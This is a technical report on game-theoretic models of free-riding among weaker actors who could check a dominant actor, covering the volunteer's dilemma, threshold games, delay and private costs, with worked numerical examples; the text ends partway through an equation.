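# Free-riding among actors who could check a dominant one

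## What does it mean for several weaker actors to check a stronger one?

Several weaker actors check a stronger one when they use their own resources to stop or restrain it from gaining at their expense. States do this when they arm or ally against a rising power, and shareholders do it when they dismiss managers who run a company for their own benefit. In this report, the stronger party is the dominant actor, the weaker parties are checkers, and a challenge is an act against the dominant actor that uses a checker's own resources. A successful challenge usually protects every checker, including those that took no part in it. Each checker may therefore prefer to leave the challenge to others, so a group that could easily stop the dominant actor may fail to do so. Economists have studied this incentive since the 1960s, and international relations scholars later used it to explain why threatened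 states respond late or not at all.

### A game with three checkers

Suppose three checkers, A, B and C, face a dominant actor. Each of them gains 10 if anyone stops it. A checker that challenges it loses 4, whether or not the challenge succeeds, and a checker that stays out loses nothing. All three choose at the same time, and none can make a binding promise.

Stopping the dominant actor is a public good for these three. Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) defines a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the other members of a group if any member consumes it. A good is therefore public only in relation to a particular group. Stopping the dominant actor is a loss to that actor, and it may be good or bad for outsiders. Olson noted that one country's military spending can be a public good at home and a "public bad" abroad.

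Suppose for now that one challenger is enough. If B challenges, A receives 10 by staying out and 6 by also challenging, so A does better to free-ride, taking the benefit and leaving the challenge to B. If nobody else challenges, A receives 6 by challenging and 0 by staying out.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. "A challenges while B and C stay out" is an equilibrium because A would fall from 6 to 0 by withdrawing, and B or C would fall from 10 to 6 by joining. Two others like it have B or C as the challenger. All three require some way of settling who challenges, and where nothing distinguishes the checkers, it is hard to see how they would arrive at any of them. Game theorists then look for an equilibrium in which all the checkers behave alike. Here that has to be a mixed equilibrium, in which actors choose between their options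 with definite probabilities. In this game each checker challenges with a probability of about 0.37. The chance that at least one of the other two challenges is then 0.6, so staying out is worth 6 on average, the same as challenging, and no checker gains by switching. About one time in four, all three stay out and the dominant actor wins.

A checker is pivotal when its own choice decides whether the challenge succeeds. In this game, a self-interested checker has a reason to challenge only if it might be pivotal. By challenging, it loses 4 for certain and gains 10 only if it is pivotal, so a challenge is worthwhile when it thinks the probability of being pivotal is above 0.4. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) use the same condition in general form in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*. With the benefit set at 1, a checker is indifferent when the probability of being pivotal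 equals the amount it loses by challenging.

### Three ways a challenge can succeed

How often a checker is pivotal depends on what it takes to stop the dominant actor. One challenger may be enough, as above. There may instead be a threshold, the minimum number of challengers needed to succeed. Or success may depend on total effort, so that every contribution improves the odds but none is decisive. The table gives A's payoff under each rule. The total-effort payoffs are based on the assumption that each challenger adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success.

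| Rule | A's choice | No other challenges | One other challenges | Both others challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One challenger suffices | Challenge | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | Stay out | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Two challengers needed | Challenge | −4 | 6 | 6 |
| | Stay out | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total effort | Challenge | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| | Stay out | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Under the total-effort rule, A does better by staying out whatever the others do, because challenging would gain it an expected 3 and lose it 4. All three reason the same way, so each ends with 0, though each would have had 5 if all had challenged. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes collective action in general as having that structure. The other two rules do not produce a prisoner's dilemma. Where one challenger is enough, an actor that expects nobody else to challenge does better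 by challenging, which makes the game a volunteer's dilemma.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew attention to how much depends on the rule for combining individual contributions to a public good. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, but the amount of the good may instead equal the largest single contribution, the "best shot", or the smallest, the "weakest link". Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the difference with a city's defences. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined work, total effort matters. If the wall's height varies, the enemy comes over at the lowest point. If there are several walls one behind another, only the highest counts. A threshold game can represent much of this with yes-or-no choices. A threshold of one resembles the best shot, and a threshold equal to the whole group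 resembles the weakest link because each member has a veto.

Adding checkers has a different effect under each rule. When one challenger is enough, the task gets no harder as the group grows and more members could do it, but each member also has more people to leave it to. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) point out this tension in *Let Me, or Let George?* and note that in the symmetric equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, the probability that nobody acts rises with group size.

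Nöldeke and Peña prove that when success requires a fixed minimum of two or more challengers, adding identical members to the group lowers the probability of success, even though it provides spare challengers. This holds even in the best equilibrium in which all members behave alike. The result does not cover groups that can assign roles. If two challengers are enough and the group can agree on which two will fight, additional members do not lower the probability of success.

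In the total-effort case, success depends on the sum of the checkers' contributions. Each checker chooses how much to contribute, at 4 per unit, and a total of X units succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−X), so each further unit helps less than the last. A single checker stops contributing when another unit would bring it less than 4, which happens when the probability of success reaches 60 per cent. A second identical checker would also gain less than 4 from adding another unit, so the total stays the same, and it does so with three checkers or ten. If they maximised their joint gain instead, three would reach about 87 per cent and ten 96 per cent. Varian proves that, with identical actors, equilibrium effort always stays constant as their number grows, while the efficient amount increases. Adding checkers therefore doesn't weaken the challenge in this case, but it widens the gap between what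 they do and what would be best for them.

### Free-riding, coordination failure and bandwagoning

A checker may stay out because it is free-riding or because it expects a challenge to fail. In the game where two challengers are needed, A is free-riding if it stays out because both others are going to act and the challenge will succeed without it. If neither of the others is going to act, A stays out because it would lose 4 by challenging alone and achieve nothing. This is a coordination failure, and it can stop a group from acting even when every member would gladly give up 4 to be sure of receiving 10. As Nöldeke and Peña note, inaction by everyone is always an equilibrium when more than one challenger is needed. It is not an equilibrium when one challenger is enough, because any checker that expected the others to stay out would act.

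Coordination failure and free-riding look the same to an observer, because in both cases the checker does not act. They differ in how the checker would respond to news that others are about to act. A checker caught in a coordination failure would join once it was sure of enough partners, whereas a free-rider would treat the same news as a reason to stay out. In the two-challenger game, the same actor can respond either way. Actor A joins if it expects one partner and stays out if it expects two. A promise of support can therefore lead others to join a challenge or to stay out of it, depending on how many promises have already been made.

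Psychologists have also separated the two motives. Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, call them greed and the "fear of being gypped", meaning the fear of contributing to an effort that falls short. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal, who introduced the threshold game, analysed a version in which contributors get their money back if too few contribute. A refund can remove the fear but not the greed. In the table, it would change A's −4 to 0 and leave the tempting 10 unchanged. Subscription campaigns can offer refunds, but an actor that has fought a stronger one and lost can rarely recover its losses and may also face retaliation, so the version without refunds is usually the better model of a challenge.

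When the group needs every member, nobody can free-ride, because staying out destroys the benefit. The fear is then the only reason left to stay out. This is why Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free-riding to be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

A potential checker bandwagons when it joins the dominant actor. Unlike a free-rider, who hopes that the challenge succeeds, a bandwagoner has staked something on its failure, and it does more damage to the common cause than an abstainer does. Suppose again that two challengers out of three are needed. A and B can still win if C abstains, but if C lends its strength to the dominant actor, the threshold may rise to three when only two potential challengers are left. Scholars of international relations disagree about how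 common bandwagoning is. Some expect balancing instead, in which states arm or ally against the strongest or most threatening power. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, names Kenneth Waltz as a leading proponent of the view that balancing predominates.

### Two meanings of "more checkers"

The number of checkers can grow in two ways. A fourth actor, D, may join with its own strength and its own stake in the outcome. The checkers' combined stake then rises from 30 to 40, while A, B and C remain as strong as before and each still gains 10 from a successful challenge. Alternatively, the same resources may be split among more actors, as when an empire's neighbours break up into smaller states or a large shareholder sells its shares to many small ones. The combined stake is still 30, but each actor's part of it is smaller.

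Splitting is the less favourable of the two, and how much harm it does depends on what happens to the cost of a challenge. If the cost stays at 4, because retaliation falls just as heavily on a small actor, dividing the original stake among eight checkers leaves each with a gain of only 3.75. None of them would then challenge alone, even if certain that nobody else would. If cost and strength shrink along with the stake, the ratio of cost to gain stays at 0.4, but a challenge that one checker could once mount alone takes three. This turns the volunteer's dilemma into a threshold game, in which nobody acting is an equilibrium.

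Formal results about "group size" usually concern only one of these changes. Nöldeke and Peña hold the threshold and each member's cost and benefit fixed, which corresponds to adding actors whose help the group does not strictly need. They contrast this with a threshold that grows in proportion to the group, as it would if the same total strength were divided among more actors. Palfrey and Rosenthal argued that in that case the mixed equilibria disappear once the group is large enough, so only equilibria with settled roles can sustain a challenge.

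Newcomers also differ from existing members, and this can matter more than their number. Varian considers actors whose costs of acting vary at random. Under total effort, the actor with the lowest cost determines the outcome, so adding actors makes success more likely, because a larger group is likelier to include someone with a low cost. Under the weakest-link rule, the actor with the highest cost determines the outcome, so adding actors makes success less likely. Neither effect appears when the actors are identical.

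### From Olson's claim to buck-passing

Olson argued that unless a group is quite small, or coercion or some other special device makes people act in the common interest, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group ...". He meant this to hold even where all members agree about the goal and how to reach it. This was contrary to the common assumption among earlier social scientists that a group would act on a common interest if its members were rational and knew their interest. Olson also claimed that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", meaning that larger groups fall further short of the best amount of a public good and are less likely to obtain any of it.

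He gave three reasons, whose effects accumulate. In a larger group, each person receives a smaller fraction of the total benefit. It is also less likely that any member or small set of members gains enough to justify paying the whole cost. And the costs of organising rise with the number of people to organise. One of his examples was the shareholders of a large corporation, who have the legal power to dismiss a bad management. A typical shareholder who campaigned for this would pay the costs and probably fail, and even if the campaign succeeded, nearly all the gains would go to the other shareholders.

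Olson's claim was narrower than the label "zero contribution thesis", which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom says was soon attached to it. He distinguished three sorts of group. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone, and he presumed that it would usually be provided. In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains that much, but members notice whether others contribute, and the good may or may not be provided. A "latent" group, where no one's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else, is the only sort in which he ruled out voluntary action without separate rewards or penalties for individuals.

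By this classification, A, B and C are a privileged group when one challenger suffices, since each would give up 4 to gain 10. They would still be one if a million identical checkers joined them. Olson dismissed this possibility in a footnote as "surely empirically trivial", because the goods large groups want normally cost far more than any one member stands to gain. In another footnote he allowed that a privileged group might fail because every member wrongly expects another to act, but he doubted that all of them would make that mistake permanently. The mixed equilibrium is more worrying than the case he described, because all three checkers stay out about a quarter of the time even though each correctly judges how likely the others are to act.

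International relations scholars found the same incentive among states. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, trace their account to Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz held that a system with several great powers is prone to two opposite errors. States may tie themselves to reckless allies and follow them into war (chain-ganging), or they may leave others to stop a rising power (buck-passing). He saw buck-passing in the years before the Second World War. With only two superpowers, he argued, neither can pass the buck, because no smaller ally could face the opposing superpower alone. In the game's terms, an actor is always pivotal when it is the only one capable of checking the dominant actor.

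Buck-passing differs somewhat from free-riding in Olson's theory. Christensen and Snyder give two motives for it. The first, avoiding unnecessary costs, is also Olson's. The second is the expectation of coming out relatively stronger while the other powers weaken each other. The payoffs of 10 and 4 do not account for this second motive. A checker that gains from its partners' losses has a reason to hold back even when its help would decide the outcome.

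## Why would each checker leave the challenge to another?

A checker that profits from its partners' losses has a reason to hold back. Checkers with no such rivalry may also hold back, even when any of them would challenge if it were alone. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) provides the standard model of this problem. There are n identical checkers, and each receives b if at least one of them challenges the dominant actor. A checker that challenges loses c, which is smaller than b. If several challenge, each loses the full c and the benefit stays at b. All of them choose at the same time and know one another's payoffs. The earlier game in which one challenger out of three was enough is the case n = 3, b = 10 and c = 4.

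### The mixed equilibrium

Suppose every checker stays out with the same probability, q. Each has n − 1 partners, and the chance that all of them stay out is q^(n−1). Staying out therefore pays b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average, while challenging pays b − c for certain. If staying out paid more, everyone would stay out, and then any one of them would gain by challenging. If challenging paid more, everyone would challenge, and any one of them could safely withdraw. In equilibrium the two must pay the same:

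b(1 − q^(n−1)) = b − c, which gives q^(n−1) = c/b.

Each checker thus challenges with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody does is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The formulas require at least two checkers, since a lone checker has no one to wait for and always challenges. The table gives the results when the cost is 0.4 times the benefit.

| Checkers | Chance that a given checker challenges | Average number of challengers | Chance that nobody challenges |
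|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.92 | just under 0.40 |

Ten potential challengers are less reliable than two. Any one checker, A, is willing to go either way only if the chance that all its partners stay out is exactly 0.4. A's own cost and benefit determine that figure, so it is the same whether A has one partner or nine. Nine partners together are therefore just as likely to produce a challenger as one partner is, and each of the nine acts much less often. The dominant actor wins when A and all its partners stay out, which happens with probability 0.4 × q, where q is the chance that any one checker stays out. Adding checkers raises q, from 0.4 with two checkers to 0.9 with ten. As q approaches 1, the chance that nobody acts approaches 0.4.

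The chance that all the checkers stay out never exceeds c/b, so the problem is mild when c is small relative to b. If c were 1 instead of 4, this would happen 1 per cent of the time in a group of two, about 8 per cent in a group of ten, and never more than 10 per cent in a group of any size.

In equilibrium each checker receives 6 on average, exactly what it could have secured by challenging outright, so none of them gains from the chance to free-ride. Diekmann drew attention to this low payoff. The group's loss grows with its size. Three checkers receive 18 between them, when a single challenge would have given them 26. Ten receive 60 instead of 96. Most of this loss comes from occasions when nobody acts. With three checkers, these account for about 6.6 of the missing 8, and the other 1.4 comes from several checkers making the same challenge.

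The three checkers could act at random and still seldom fail. If they all adopted the probability that was best for them jointly, each would challenge with a probability of about 0.63, and all three would stay out only 5 per cent of the time. With ten checkers, the best common probability is 0.30, and all ten would stay out less than 3 per cent of the time. Diekmann considered this kind of solution under the name "superrationality", the idea that players in identical positions should choose as if choosing for everyone. The checkers would not keep to it, because it is not an equilibrium. If A expects B and C to challenge with a probability of 0.63, it averages 8.7 by staying out and 7.0 by challenging with the same probability.

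### Choosing the one who acts

The game also has n equilibria in which nobody randomises, one for each possible challenger. In each, exactly one checker acts, which avoids both failure and duplicated challenges. With three checkers, the challenger gets 6, the same as in the mixed equilibrium, and the other two get 10 each, which is 4 more than in the mixed equilibrium.

Such an arrangement needs no enforcement once everyone believes in it. Suppose the three draw lots and A loses. If A is sure that B and C will stay out, it challenges out of self-interest, because challenging yields 6 and staying out yields 0. Before the draw, each checker's expected payoff is 8.7, compared with 6 in the mixed equilibrium. But the checkers lack a way of agreeing on who will challenge. Each wants another to do it, and the loser of a draw may refuse to act in the hope that the others will draw again. Diekmann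 therefore concluded that there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can communicate freely.

A checker can also improve its position by committing not to act. If C convinces A and B that it will never challenge, they are left with the two-checker game. Each challenges with a probability of 0.6, and the chance that somebody acts rises from 75 to 84 per cent, even though there is one fewer potential challenger. C's average payoff rises from 6 to 8.4, while A and B still average 6. But all three have the same reason to withdraw first, and if they all commit at once, nobody is left to stop the dominant actor.

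Differences between the checkers may settle who makes the challenge without any discussion. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on whatever option stands out to all of them. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) applied this idea to a group in which one member can act more easily than the rest. That member is the obvious choice, and the others free-ride on it because they are weaker. This works only if the strong member accepts its role as what Diekmann called the "rational hero". If it refuses and the others keep relying on it, they all lose.

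### How good a forecast is the mixed equilibrium?

The argument for the mixed equilibrium is that it is the only one in which identical checkers behave alike. Diekmann notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory, which is meant to identify a single equilibrium in any game, selects the mixed equilibrium for this reason.

Real checkers are rarely so alike, and some groups can assign roles much more easily than others. Bystanders at an emergency, one of Diekmann's applications, may be strangers who have a few seconds to decide and can't see what the others are doing. The members of a price cartel, another of his examples, know one another and may have discussed who will punish a firm that undercuts the agreed price. Governments facing a rising power can confer for years, and geography often shows which of them should move first. For three such governments, the one-in-four chance of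 inaction is a better estimate of the risk if they fail to agree on a challenger than of the overall risk that they will do nothing.

A more technical weakness is that a checker in the mixed equilibrium does equally well whether it challenges or stays out, so it has no reason to challenge with a probability of 0.37 rather than 0.2 or 0.9. The value of 0.37 keeps the other checkers indifferent. Each checker's probability therefore depends on the others' payoffs, which has strange results when the checkers are unequal.

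Take two checkers, A and B, for which a challenge costs 4, so that each challenges with a probability of 0.6. Suppose A then finds a method that lowers its cost to 1. A still challenges with a probability of 0.6, because B's payoffs have not changed and so neither has the probability that keeps B indifferent between challenging and waiting. B, however, now challenges with a probability of 0.9, because A is indifferent only if there is a 10 per cent chance that B will not challenge. Diekmann showed that, in general, the checker with the lowest cost relative to its benefit is the least likely to act in this equilibrium. For example, if three people see someone drowning and only one of them can swim, the swimmer is less likely to attempt a rescue than either of the others.

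That prediction is hard to believe, and when Diekmann tested the two-player game on students, the player with the lower cost acted more often. The prediction about group size also has only partial support. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that in experiments each person does act less often in a larger group, but inaction by everyone typically does not become more common. Part of the reason may be that the model's payoffs assume everyone would rather someone else acted. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that blood banks and Wikipedia survive because a minority of people would rather do the job themselves.

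The mixed equilibrium is most useful for showing how an incentive works. Its exact percentages are less reliable, especially when the checkers differ in ways they can all see.

### Waiting for someone else

So far, each checker has had one chance to act, without seeing what the others did. But a state that stays out in January can usually still act in June. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie 1994) distinguishes the first situation from one in which players can observe one another. Each player then chooses how long to wait in the hope that somebody else will act first, rather than whether to act.

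Game theorists call this a war of attrition. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988) defines it for two players, who each choose when to concede. A player gains less by conceding later, but at any moment does better if the other concedes first. Here the players are the checkers, and the one that concedes stops waiting and challenges the dominant actor.

Suppose three checkers each lose 1 unit a month while the dominant actor is unchecked, a challenger loses 4 units whenever it acts, and all three know this. A checker that waits loses 1 unit a month but avoids losing 4 if another challenges first. Waiting and challenging are equally good for it when the other two together challenge at an average rate of once every four months. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each therefore challenges at an average rate of once every eight months, and the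 first challenge comes after 2.7 months on average. The average delay is 2 months with two checkers and 3.6 months with ten, and it approaches 4 months as the group grows.

Unlike the game with a single chance, this one always ends in a challenge, but free-riding delays it. Each of the three checkers loses an average of 2.7 from waiting and another 1.3 from its one-in-three chance of being the challenger. The total is 4, the same as if it had challenged on the first day. With ten checkers, each loses 3.6 from waiting and 0.4 from the chance of being the challenger, which again makes 4. In a larger group, each checker loses less on average from challenging, but the longer wait cancels out that entire gain.

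Shapira and Eshel, in *On the Volunteer Dilemma I*, prove a similar result for animals that risk death. They use Richard Dawkins's example of penguins hesitating at the water's edge because a seal may be lying in wait. The penguins cannot know until one dives, and all of them will starve if none does. Let D be the diver's risk of being killed and s the rate at which a waiting penguin dies. If both are constant, each of n penguins dives at the rate s(1 − D)/((n − 1)D), and its chance of survival is 1 − D, the same as if it had dived at once. The size of the group does not affect that chance. A higher s does not affect it either, because the penguins then dive sooner by exactly enough to compensate.

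The result holds even if some of the checkers die during the wait. In Shapira and Eshel's equilibrium, a checker need not act early for fear of losing its partners and facing the danger alone, because the survivors of a shrinking group each become quicker to volunteer. This depends on one volunteer being enough and on the volunteer's risk not increasing as the group shrinks. If a challenge needs several participants to succeed, losing a partner could make it fail.

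As in the game with a single chance, the checkers could avoid all this if they knew whose task it was. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, show that when the wait can go on forever, each member of the group has an equilibrium in which they act immediately and the others never do. If B and C will wait indefinitely, A does best to act on the first day, and if A is always about to act, B and C do best to wait. Since the same is true with B or C in A's place, the checkers cannot work out which of them should act just from knowing that they can wait.

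### Delay against a growing dominant actor

In the monthly example, the challenger's loss from making a challenge stayed the same. But an unchecked dominant actor often grows, so waiting increases that loss and reduces the benefit of a challenge. Suppose the three checkers can challenge once a year. Stopping the dominant actor is worth 10 to each of them in the first year, 9 in the second and 8 in the third, because some of the damage is already done. The challenger loses 4 in the first year, 5 in the second and 6 in the third. By the fourth year, the benefit and the loss are both 7, so a challenge is no longer worth making.

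*Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon* (Otsubo and Rapoport, 2008) analyses games of this type, in which payoffs fall with delay and time runs out. *Other-regarding Preferences in Experimental Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas* (Lin, 2013) sets out the calculation for two players. The calculation works backwards from the last year and extends easily to three players.

The third year is the last chance to challenge, so it works like the original game with a cost of 6 and a benefit of 8. The chance that both of A's partners stay out must be 6/8, and reaching that year with the dominant actor still unchecked is worth 2 to each checker. In the second year, challenging therefore pays 4, while staying out pays 9 if a partner acts and 2 if neither does. The two choices pay the same on average when the chance that both partners stay out is 5/7. In the first year, a checker gets 4 if nobody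 acts, and the same reasoning puts the chance that both partners stay out at 4/6.

| Year | Benefit | Cost | Chance that a given checker challenges | Chance that somebody challenges, if nobody has yet | Chance that the dominant actor is still unchecked at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

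If the checkers had only one chance to act, at least one would challenge in the first year 75 per cent of the time. With two further chances, that figure falls to 46 per cent, because staying out is less dangerous when a checker whose partners also stay out can try again the next year. The extra chances only slightly reduce how often the dominant actor escapes altogether, from 25 per cent of the time to 21 per cent. In another third of cases, it is challenged only after challenging has become harder. With ten checkers, the chance of a first-year challenge falls to 36 per cent and the dominant actor escapes 32 per cent of the time.

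In these equilibria, a dominant actor is safer from an early challenge if it expands gradually, because a later challenge would still be worthwhile. If it were going to be unstoppable by the second year, the fallback of challenging it then would be worth nothing, and the chance of an immediate challenge would return to 75 per cent. If it grew more slowly, so that a challenge in the second year still brought a net gain of 5, the chance would drop to 28 per cent. In Shapira and Eshel's formula for changing risks, players likewise volunteer faster while the volunteer's risk is rising, and nobody volunteers until later if the risk is falling quickly enough.

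A time limit can also settle who acts, which an endless wait could not. Suppose a challenge in the fourth year would still bring a small gain to A, but not to B or C. If no one had acted by then, A would challenge alone. B and C would therefore wait in the third year. Knowing this, A would challenge that year, since a challenge is worth more to it then than a year later. The same reasoning applies to the second year and then to the first, so A challenges at once. Bilodeau and Slivinski prove that this holds generally when the time available is limited. The volunteer is the checker for whom acting would stay worthwhile longest, which, other things being equal, is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. A checker therefore does better if the others believe it will soon lose interest.

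This argument does not help checkers that are exactly equal, because their windows close at the same time. Otsubo and Rapoport's experimental subjects were in that position and largely failed to arrange for one person to act immediately. But perfect equality is rare. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information*, study two players who would receive different payoffs on leaving the contest and whose payoffs while it lasts vary at random. If the players' behaviour depends only on current conditions, there is no equilibrium in which they randomise, however small the difference and the variation. Long delays among checkers that know one another's costs are therefore harder to explain than the monthly example suggests, and uncertainty about those costs may be the more likely cause.

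Procrastination may also explain why each checker leaves the challenge to another. Shi (2025) analyses two players who may give too much weight to the present when the cost of volunteering comes before the benefit. If the cost is small enough, or the players' bias towards the present is similar enough, there is always an equilibrium in which both hold back for an unpredictable time. The delay gets longer as either player's bias increases.

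## If one challenger is enough, when do more checkers help?

In Diekmann's game, each checker after the first makes it more likely that nobody challenges the dominant actor. All the checkers in that game face the same cost, and everyone knows it. Real checkers often know much less about one another. A government may know roughly how many casualties its voters would accept, or how badly an embargo would hurt its industries, while its neighbours can only guess. If costs differ and each checker knows only its own, a larger group has an advantage that is missing from Diekmann's game, because it is more likely to include a checker whose cost is low. Whether this outweighs free-riding depends mainly on how low a checker's cost could be.

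### When each checker knows only its own cost

Let v be the benefit that each of n checkers receives if at least one of them challenges. Each checker has its own cost of challenging, c, which the others do not know. They know only F(x), the probability that a given checker's cost is x or less. The costs are independent, so a checker learns nothing about the others' costs from its own.

A checker that challenges gets v − c for certain. One that stays out gets v if any of its partners challenges, and nothing otherwise. The payoff from staying out does not depend on the checker's own cost, so a checker challenges if its cost is low enough. Call the highest cost at which it does so c*. Each partner then stays out with probability 1 − F(c*), and all n − 1 of them stay out with probability (1 − F(c*))^(n−1). A checker whose cost is exactly c* must do equally well either way, so v − c* = v[1 − (1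 − F(c*))^(n−1)]. This simplifies to

c* = v(1 − F(c*))^(n−1).

The right-hand side is the benefit multiplied by the probability of being pivotal. Only a checker exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between challenging and staying out. Every other checker strictly prefers one option, and a checker with a lower cost is more likely to act. This removes two oddities of Diekmann's mixed equilibrium. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Group efforts when performance is determined by the "best shot"*, find a similar result for a game in which players choose how much effort to make and only the largest effort counts. When costs are private, players do not randomise in the equilibrium where they all follow the same rule.

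If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, F(c*) equals c*. With v at 0.5, a single checker challenges if its cost is below 0.5, so it fails to act half the time. With two checkers, c* = 0.5(1 − c*), which gives a cutoff of one third. Both stay out with probability (2/3)², or about 0.44. The last column of the table shows the results if costs range from 0.2 to 1 instead.

| Checkers | Cutoff, costs from 0 to 1 | Chance that nobody challenges, costs from 0 to 1 | Chance that nobody challenges, costs from 0.2 to 1 |
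|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Checkers still free-ride. If each of twenty checkers challenged whenever it would have done so alone, all twenty would stay out about one time in a million. In equilibrium, all twenty stay out 16 per cent of the time, because a checker with a cost of 0.3 or even 0.1 now leaves the task to someone else. More checkers help here only because the cutoff falls more slowly than the lowest cost in the group.

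### The lowest possible cost

The cutoff equation also determines the chance that nobody challenges in a very large group. That chance is (1 − F(c*))^n, which by that equation equals (c*/v)(1 − F(c*)). As n grows, the cutoff must fall towards c₀, the lowest cost a checker could have. If it stopped at some higher level, each checker would challenge with a fixed positive probability, so somebody in a large enough group would almost certainly act, and a checker at the cutoff would do better to stay out. F(c*) therefore approaches zero, and the chance that nobody challenges approaches c₀/v.

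This limit is zero only when costs can be as low as 0, and a large enough group then makes a challenge almost certain. When the lowest possible cost is 0.2 and the benefit is 0.5, the limit is 0.4. More checkers still help in that case, as the table shows, but the risk of inaction never falls below 40 per cent.

A positive minimum cost can also make a larger group less likely than a smaller one to produce a challenge. In the earlier three-checker game, stopping the dominant actor was worth 10 and a challenge cost 4. The next table keeps that benefit and uses 4 as the average cost, but varies how widely costs range around it. Each entry is the chance that nobody challenges.

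| Checkers | Every cost is 4 | Costs from 3 to 5 | Costs from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

With costs between 3 and 5, the game behaves much like Diekmann's, though the risk that nobody acts levels off at 30 per cent instead of 40. With costs between 0 and 8, adding a second checker raises that risk a lot, and each later one lowers it somewhat. Even a hundred checkers are slightly less reliable than one, because a lone checker's cost in this example is always below 10, so it always acts. Weesie also concluded, more generally, that the chance of success may rise with group size if the players are uncertain enough about one another's costs.

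Not every kind of difference between checkers has this effect. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, argues that a larger group can be more helpful because it is less likely to consist entirely of people who would never help. In a game with a single chance to act, that advantage can disappear quickly. Suppose three checkers in ten would never challenge, while the rest each lose 4 by challenging and gain 10 if anyone does. With one checker, nobody challenges 30 per cent of the time. That falls to 16 per cent with two checkers, but rises to 25 per cent with three and nearly 40 per cent in very large groups. With two or more checkers, these figures are the same as when everyone is willing, because the willing checkers know that some of the others may never challenge, and they challenge just often enough to make up for it. For further checkers to keep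 helping, some must lose unusually little by challenging.

### Shared costs and divided stakes

The calculations so far treat each checker's cost as a separate draw. But much of the cost of challenging a dominant actor has the same source for everyone, such as the actor's military strength or readiness to retaliate. If that actor acquires a better weapon, every checker's cost rises, so a larger group is less likely to include a checker with a low cost than it would be if the costs were separate draws.

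In the extreme case, all the checkers have the same cost, which they all know and which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The benefit is again 0.5. If the cost is above 0.5, nobody acts, and if it is lower, the checkers play Diekmann's game. The overall chance that nobody challenges is 0.50 with one checker, 0.67 with two, 0.72 with five and 0.74 with twenty. When costs were independent, going from one checker to twenty reduced that chance from 0.50 to 0.16.

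More often, costs have a shared part and an individual part. If everyone knows that the dominant actor's retaliation will cost any challenger at least 0.2, that shared part sets a minimum cost, and the limit is 0.4 however low the individual parts are. If the checkers do not know the shared part, each can estimate it from its own cost. A checker with a low cost then has reason to think that its partners' costs are low too, so one of them will probably act. This gives low-cost checkers, on which a large group depends, less incentive to act.

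A larger group also loses its advantage if new checkers don't add to the total benefit. In the first example, each added checker gained its own 0.5 from success. If the checkers instead split a total benefit of 0.5 equally, while their costs still range from 0 to 1, the chance that nobody challenges rises from 0.50 with one checker to 0.64 with two and 0.68 with five, and it approaches 0.70. Larger groups still contain checkers with lower costs, but each checker's benefit shrinks as fast as the lowest cost. An empire's neighbours would therefore gain nothing from breaking up into smaller states, even if each small state could still stop the empire alone.

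### Waiting for the cheapest challenger

Checkers that can watch one another may be able to work out, without discussion, which of them can act at the lowest cost. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, analysed a war of attrition, a waiting game in which each player knows only its own cost of acting. In the equilibrium they found, players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost acts first.

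Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg (2017), in *Preemption contests between groups*, restate the game as a special case of a broader model, which shows what determines the wait. Let T(c) be how long a checker with cost c waits, and let ρ be the rate at which it discounts the future. All costs are below the benefit, v. By waiting a little longer, the checker postpones a net gain of v − c. In return, there is a small chance that one of its n − 1 partners will act in the meantime, which would save it c. The two balance when

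T′(c) = (n − 1) × h(c) × c / [ρ(v − c)],

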